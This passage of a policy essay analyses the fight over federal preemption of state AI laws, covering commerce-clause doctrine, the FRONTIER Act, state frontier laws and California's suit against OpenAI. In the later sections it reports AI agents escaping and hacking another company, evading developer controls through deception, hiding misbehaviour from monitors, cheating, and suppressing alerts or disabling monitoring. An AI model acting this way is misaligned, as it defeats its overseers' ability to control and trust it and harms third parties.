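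Challengers therefore rely on *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), which allows a court to strike down even a neutral law if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits.

The Supreme Court's *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from any farm, in or out of the state, that kept breeding pigs in spaces too small to turn around in. California imports almost all its pork, so producers in other states bore most of the cost. The producers asked for a nearly automatic rule against state laws that control business in other states. The Court refused, reasoning that virtually all state laws have effects beyond the state's borders.

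The justices were more divided over *Pike*. Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett thought judges couldn't weigh the law's moral and health benefits against producers' costs. The other six were still willing in 2023 to weigh a neutral law's costs against its benefits, but two of them, Sotomayor and Kagan, thought the producers hadn't plausibly alleged a substantial burden. Five justices, Barrett and the four who dissented in part, thought they had.

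Bullock expects laws like New York's RAISE Act to survive, because legislators, not judges, should decide whether a safety law is worth its cost. This is probably right for laws that mainly require paperwork. A law that forced a company to retrain a model for the whole country would be a closer case, since Frazier is right that retraining costs far more than new pig pens. The challenger might still lose, because the Court in *Pike* recognized safety as a proper subject of state law.

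The *Harvard Law Review* essay argues that technology has reduced the burden of varying state laws. In *Pataki*, an early internet case, a federal court struck down a New York law on adult material because publishers couldn't tell which readers were in New York. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld Texas's age checks for pornography sites and noted how much the internet had changed. The Texas case was about free speech, so it offers only indirect guidance on commerce. And although location tools help a company show a warning to users in one state, they don't help it train a separate model for that state.

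### What usually came before preemption

Congress has faced this choice with earlier technologies. In a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, Fu and Phillips-Robins find that Congress has usually overridden state laws for one of three reasons: conflicting rules were fragmenting a national industry, one state was imposing its preferences on the rest, or the subject needed federal expertise. Congress typically set a federal rule at the same time, and it tended to act after state laws had begun to multiply but before they were entrenched.

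The regulation of car emissions followed that course. California set the first limits in the early 1960s. Carmakers opposed them, then argued that California was a special case other states need not copy. They asked for a national standard only when states such as New York and Pennsylvania considered limits of their own. Congress authorized federal limits in 1965 and overrode state ones in 1967, but it let California seek a waiver. For food labels, Congress wrote strict national rules that states could enforce but not change.

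Congress can also move quickly against a single state. Vermont's law requiring labels on genetically modified food had been in force less than a month when President Obama signed a far weaker federal standard to replace it. Experts broadly agreed that the food posed no additional risk, and about half the states had similar labeling proposals pending. Colorado's first AI law stood out as much as Vermont's, but no other state had followed it when Fu and Phillips-Robins wrote, and Colorado has since replaced it.

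Bullock's *AI Federalism* describes a slower case, the regulation of electricity. Cities regulated it first, states began to take over in 1907, and in 1935 Congress put a federal agency in charge of wholesale power sold across state lines. States still license electricians. Nobody could have divided authority this way in the 1880s, when a power station had to be within a few miles of its customers.

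By these precedents, the 2025 moratorium was itself premature, but they don't prove that Congress's usual approach was wise. Bullock concedes that passing narrow preemption laws one at a time is harder in today's polarized Congress, and few people want to spend fifty years dividing up authority over AI. A federal rule may also be less gentle than companies hope. Fu and Phillips-Robins note that the FDA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both promote uniformity, but critics blame both for slowing innovation.

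### Floors, ceilings and end dates

Most proposals in Congress are versions of four compromises, which can also be combined.

| Compromise | What states could still do | Precedent | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Pass stricter rules | Minimum wage | Rules still differ |
| Ceiling | At most, enforce the federal rule | Food labels | States can't make up for a weak federal rule |
| Ceiling with an end date | Regulate again once it expires | Internet Tax Freedom Act | Nobody knows what follows |
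| Ceiling on model development only | Regulate uses | Nuclear power, where many state laws on other matters survive | Development and use are hard to separate |

Alvarez wants federal law to set a floor that states can exceed, which protects people if Congress passes a weak law. A floor does little for a company that objects to fifty sets of rules, and it still lets a large state set the terms for everyone.

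Whether a ceiling is a good idea depends on the federal rule that comes with it. The 1966 warning on cigarette packets shows how a weak federal rule can hold states back. Bullock proposes that a ceiling should displace state laws only on about the same subjects as the federal rule covers. Under that proposal, if Congress passed transparency duties and whistleblower protections for frontier developers, the ceiling would displace the matching parts of California's SB 53 but not state laws on driverless cars. Ball's plan doesn't meet that test, because it would set transparency rules for developers but also displace state laws on algorithmic pricing, algorithmic discrimination, disclosure and mental health. It would remove state rules on pricing, for instance, without adding a federal one, so it would regulate some things now and leave others for later.

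Ball would end the displacement of state laws after three years. Bullock would prefer two, noting that ChatGPT had not been released three years before the article appeared. An end date limits the damage from a bad federal ceiling and gives Congress a reason to return to the subject. But nobody can learn how the blocked state laws would have worked while the ceiling lasts.

People who otherwise disagree support a federal ceiling on development alone. Frazier would have Congress regulate the training of frontier models and the states regulate their uses, and Fu and Phillips-Robins suggest the same division as a natural place to start. It answers the objection that a company can't train a separate model for each state, and it leaves the states in charge of hiring, insurance and other subjects they know well. The Great American AI Act would make a similar division that expires after three years.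 As Jung quotes the draft, it would displace state laws "specifically targeting artificial intelligence model development" but keep those on "distribution, offering, or use".

States could exploit that wording. California banned the sale of certain pork, which didn't directly regulate farms in Iowa but meant that farmers there had to change their pens if they wanted to sell in California. It could similarly ban anyone from offering a model whose developer hadn't passed an outside audit. Such a law would formally regulate offering a model, but in practice it would regulate development. Unless Congress settles in the bill which one counts, companies could spend much of the three years in court finding out.

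## What Congress, the White House and the states have done since 2025

By early December 2026 Congress had not displaced any state AI law, although supporters of federal preemption had tried through a budget bill, a defence bill and several bills devoted to AI. In 2025 most of them wanted the states to wait. By the summer of 2026 the leading bills would have Congress regulate frontier developers immediately, and the dispute was over how much state law to displace in return.

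### The moratorium and the defence bill

In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of a large budget bill. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it would have stopped states from enforcing laws that "limit", "restrict" or "regulate" AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, but not laws that made AI easier to adopt. Supporters in the Senate shortened the ban to five years to save it, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

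That vote makes the ban look less popular than it was. Ted Cruz of Texas, who had championed it in the Senate, voted to remove it after the compromise failed. The vote is good evidence that senators wouldn't suspend state laws without replacing them, but it doesn't show that 99 of them wanted the states to regulate AI.

In November supporters tried to attach preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, a yearly defence bill that Congress nearly always passes. Thirty-six state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress to object, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). They argued that AI already poses serious risks, especially to children, and that states must be free to apply existing laws and write new ones. Their case for acting early didn't depend on claims about extinction or superintelligence.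 Congress left preemption out of the bill.

### The executive order of December 2025

President Trump then acted on his own, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. In the order, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he set American "dominance" in AI as the aim and accused his predecessor of trying to "paralyze this industry". According to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework*, he told officials to work with Congress on a single national standard that would override conflicting state laws but protect children and copyright. His main complaint was that states, rather than Congress, were making the rules, and that America would lose its lead as a result.

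Until Congress passed a standard, the administration would pressure the states in three ways. A Justice Department task force would sue them, the Commerce Department would list the state laws it found too burdensome, and states that didn't comply could lose federal money, including broadband grants, according to AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

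The list was due on 11 March 2026, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* (2026), in the law firm Jenner & Block's May newsletter to clients, reported that the department still hadn't published it. The delay weakened the threat to funding, because states couldn't tell which laws they would have to repeal to keep their grants.

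The lawsuits began with Colorado, whose AI law was the only one the order named. In April 2026 the Justice Department joined xAI's lawsuit against the law. This appears to have been the first time since the order that the federal government asked a court to strike down a state AI law, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law*.

The Justice Department argued that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in how their products affect racial groups or the sexes, while exempting some discrimination meant to increase diversity. This argument didn't concern timing, and a federal law with the same terms would be open to much the same objection, so the suit doesn't help anyone decide whether states should wait for Congress.

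Colorado's legislators replaced the law in May. The administration can claim some of the credit, although the governor had wanted changes from the start.

In March 2026 the White House also published a National AI Legislative Framework, which Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* describes as part of the same campaign against state rules. Only Congress could turn it into law. Jay Obernolte, who was drafting a House bill, wanted to enact it through several bills, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

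### The Great American AI Act

At the beginning of June Trump signed another order, on AI security. It set up a voluntary arrangement in which developers show the government some frontier models before release, so that officials can check them for national security and cybersecurity risks. The Daily Signal reports that the government would get 30 days for this review. Even a voluntary review was a real concession to people who want checks before harm occurs.

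The next day, OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal law, in the same week that Sam Altman met congressional leaders (Khan 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). On 4 June, Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act.

Trahan argued for acting now, saying that AI's threats "are here and growing by the day". The draft's main duties would fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, Roll Call reports. They would have to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The draft defines this as a foreseeable and material risk of death or injury to more than 50 people or of more than $1 billion in property damage. Developers could owe up to $1 million a day for violations. The Future of Privacy Forum found that most of these duties closely follow state laws, so the main change for a developer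 already complying in California would be the twice-yearly audits.

Most objections were to the three-year preemption of state laws on model development. Trahan's office said it would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and part of another California law on watermarks. Frontier safety laws in California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and state attorneys general could still enforce the federal version.

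House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times. Brad Carson, who runs the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". Public Citizen, a consumer group, called the draft "a disastrous proposal that Big Tech is celebrating" in *Obernolte-Trahan Bill Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children*. Some conservatives disliked it too. Chip Roy, a Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Axios' *AI+ Government* reports that the White House had been sceptical of any bill with strict requirements for companies.

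Trahan thought AI was moving so fast that Congress had to regulate it now, while Carson thought the same speed meant states had to stay free to respond. Carson's argument is stronger for harms that Congress hasn't addressed, such as harms from products that didn't exist when members wrote the bill. It is weaker for the duties that the draft copied from the states, because residents would have kept most of that protection.

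### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the sections on frontier models and introduced them as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) quotes Scott Peters, a California Democrat, saying Congress must act "before this technology outruns us", and Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia calling the situation a "four-alarm fire". Obernolte emphasized clear rules and American leadership, an argument that applied equally well a year earlier.

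The bill divides developers into three tiers, each with all the duties of the ones below. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets them out:

| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new frontier model; report critical safety incidents |
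| Large | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; pay for a yearly outside audit |
| Very large | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in such spending over three years | Submit to continuous assessment by a licensed verifier |

The middle tier resembles the spending test that Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed. They suggested $1 billion in one year, but the bill's figure works out at about $333 million a year, so the bill would cover smaller companies. The bill also keeps the computation threshold they wanted to replace. A safety framework has to cover only the developer's frontier models, so a small but capable model like o1-mini could still fall outside it.

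The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) makes this harder to fix because it lets officials raise the computation and spending thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them would help if computing gets cheaper and ordinary companies start to cross the thresholds. But if small models turn out to be dangerous, as Newsom feared when he vetoed SB 1047, only another act of Congress could extend the rules to them.

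The verifiers would have to judge whether a company has reduced its risks enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. This is the cost-benefit test that Furman prefers to the precautionary principle. It requires the kind of probability estimate that Narayanan and Kapoor say nobody can justify, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. The bill would protect a licensed verifier from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless it committed wilful misconduct, which would make it easier to find people willing to do the work but give them less reason to be careful.

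The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's release, its use inside the company or its further development if the secretary finds that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed only on a new finding based on current facts. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order, and could later go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and deliberate ones could lead to prison.

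This is a trigger, and its expiry dates limit the harm from a false alarm. But it might not work in time. Verifiers have 72 hours to refer an imminent risk to the secretary, and the attack on Hugging Face faded within days, so an order could have arrived too late to stop it. The order might still have prevented the next attack.

Neither the president nor any other federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. The provision would protect companies from improvised bans and prevent a president from relying only on personal judgement, which Trump has said he would do.

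The FRONTIER Act would preempt a narrower range of state law than the June draft. It would displace only new state duties on developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. States could still apply general laws, regulate how businesses use AI and protect children. But the act's preemption has no expiry date, while the June draft's would have ended after three years.

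The clause bars states from adopting or enforcing anything that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in those areas. According to Trahan's summary, it is aimed at California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. But a state whose law was already in force could argue that its obligations weren't new.

Several groups thought the bill was an improvement. ARI published *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026). In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, called the bill the strongest AI safety proposal so far. A LessWrong post, *Congress moves at tech pace*, criticized the sponsors for dropping the June draft's whistleblower protection. Without it, an employee could be fired for reporting a danger to the government through the bill's confidential channel. This gap is serious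 because the Hugging Face investigation shows how much outsiders depend on what a company lets them see.

Trahan said Congress had to act "before the next major incident", according to Capitol Releases. But by September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no action on the bill after its referral to two House committees on the day its sponsors introduced it.

### The Senate draft and the November proposals

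In September, days after Coxon's resignation and the warnings that followed, Reuters reported that senators were drafting a tougher bill. Stan (2026) summarizes the terms in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, as described by Senate aides and others close to the talks. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, meaning they must design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

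The negotiators were Cruz, the Republican leader John Thune and the Minnesota Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Fourteen months after his moratorium failed, Cruz was discussing a power to stop products before anyone had been hurt, which is close to the licensing Musk asked for in 2017. He still wanted preemption. The three had not yet agreed on who would test the models or how much power the government would have. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. No text had appeared when Stan wrote.

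On 19 November Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, released the outline of a SAFE AI Act with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat. The act would require safety frameworks and incident reports, fine companies for violations and let the government stop a model that poses a serious and immediate danger. Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy says it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

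Jacobs argued that companies are writing their own rules while their models break into other companies' systems. Beyer wanted Congress to move quickly but "get it right". The three were still collecting advice on the text. Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act the same day, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | For how long | What companies would have to do |
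|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | Most laws that regulate AI | Ten years, later five | Nothing new |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Laws specifically on model development | Three years | Frameworks, incident reports, audits twice a year |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers about transparency, audits and incident reports | No end date | Much the same, plus obeying emergency orders |
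| Senate draft, September 2026 | State AI laws, to an unpublished extent | Unpublished | Duty of care; no release if the government blocks it |
| SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | None that are stricter | Not applicable | Frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, obeying emergency orders |

Every one of these proposals since the moratorium failed would require something of the companies. The argument that nobody knows enough to regulate frontier developers has mostly disappeared from the bills, though officials still make it in speeches. The proposals' treatment of state law has changed less steadily. The FRONTIER Act would give companies a single national rule on three subjects, while the SAFE AI Act would not do so on any.

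### Frontier laws in the states

The states acted sooner. Newsom signed California's SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The law follows the California Report's advice to get more information from developers while the evidence is incomplete. Unlike SB 1047, it doesn't forbid the release of an unreasonably risky model.

SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a safety framework and report catastrophic risks to the state every quarter, according to *GUARDRAILS Act 2026 Explained*. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model. The law protects employees who report dangers, and the company must tell them about that right and give them a way to raise concerns anonymously.

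New York's RAISE Act started out harsher. Before Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, she negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum penalty for a repeat violation from $30 million to $3 million. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in the spring of 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum compares all three with the June draft in Congress:

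| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | June federal draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting a critical incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation per day |

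A developer can meet all these deadlines by reporting everything within 24 hours, so the differences are inconvenient but don't conflict. The penalties are small for companies this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that SB 53 treats as large, and a far smaller share of OpenAI's or Google's. Fines under the federal draft could be larger, since they would total $365 million for a violation that lasted a year.

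A bigger weakness of the state laws is how narrowly they define an incident. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that they generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, although they also cover a model that uses deception to evade its developer's controls. Agents that escape and hack another company without injuring anybody may therefore not trigger the reporting duty unless they also used such deception. The federal draft, the FRONTIER Act, would count loss of control by itself. If the purpose of reporting is to learn from near misses before a disaster, the federal definition is better.

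Other states have been more tentative. Virginia considered licensing independent verifiers, then passed SB 384, which orders a study of the idea. Since January 2026, Texas has banned AI systems designed to manipulate people into harm or to discriminate against protected groups, with penalties of up to $200,000. The Texas law regulates a system's purpose, as Etzioni would prefer, and needs no computation threshold.

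### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over the Hugging Face break-in. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. Bonta wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them.

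Bonta makes two main claims. The first is that OpenAI is a public nuisance under state law because its conduct could endanger the public, its institutions and critical infrastructure. States and cities have used the same doctrine against makers of lead paint and opioids, with mixed results. The second is that OpenAI's promises about safety and security are deceptive. Bonta alleges that the company has trained models that cheat, hide their misbehaviour from monitors and attack third parties. He also points to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

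California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). This matters because courts generally compensate only foreseeable injuries, as the Stanford panel pointed out. After several companies have disclosed similar break-ins, the next company will find it harder to say that nobody could have expected one.

OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified. It said it had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards. This reply may help OpenAI in court, but it is also a fairly good argument for a rule that covers every lab. Bonta is using OpenAI's disclosures against it, so companies may publish less unless a law requires them to.

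Opponents of new AI laws have long said that courts can deal with harm under existing law, and this case will test that argument. Neither of California's two legal claims needs an AI statute, and Florida had already sued OpenAI and Altman for deceptive practices, including concealing ChatGPT's dangers from children, according to the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*. The FRONTIER Act would leave such general laws in place. But California filed its case four months after the break-in, and a judgment could take years. If Bonta gets the order he wants, a judge will in effect be writing safety rules for a frontier developer, with less technical help than an agency would have.

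### The elections and the position in December

In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. The poll is good evidence that voters would tolerate stricter rules, but it can't settle which rules they want or whether Congress or the states should write them. Someone who thinks AI is developing too fast could still dislike every bill described here.

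Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take control in January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) writes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the campaign. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks the new Congress could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, and Smith links the loss to the change in Congress. Investors may well have expected stricter rules, though a fall over a few days can have many causes.

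The new majority will make a moratorium without federal rules very unlikely, since House Democrats rejected even the June draft. A strong federal law will still be hard to pass. Trump can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. His administration wants to displace state laws, but many Democrats and some Republicans refuse to, and a bill that only partly displaces them may not satisfy either side.

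The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it hasn't passed by then will lapse. If the FRONTIER Act is among them, its sponsors would have to introduce it again. State laws now regulate frontier developers even if Congress delays. SB 53 has been in force for almost a year, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.
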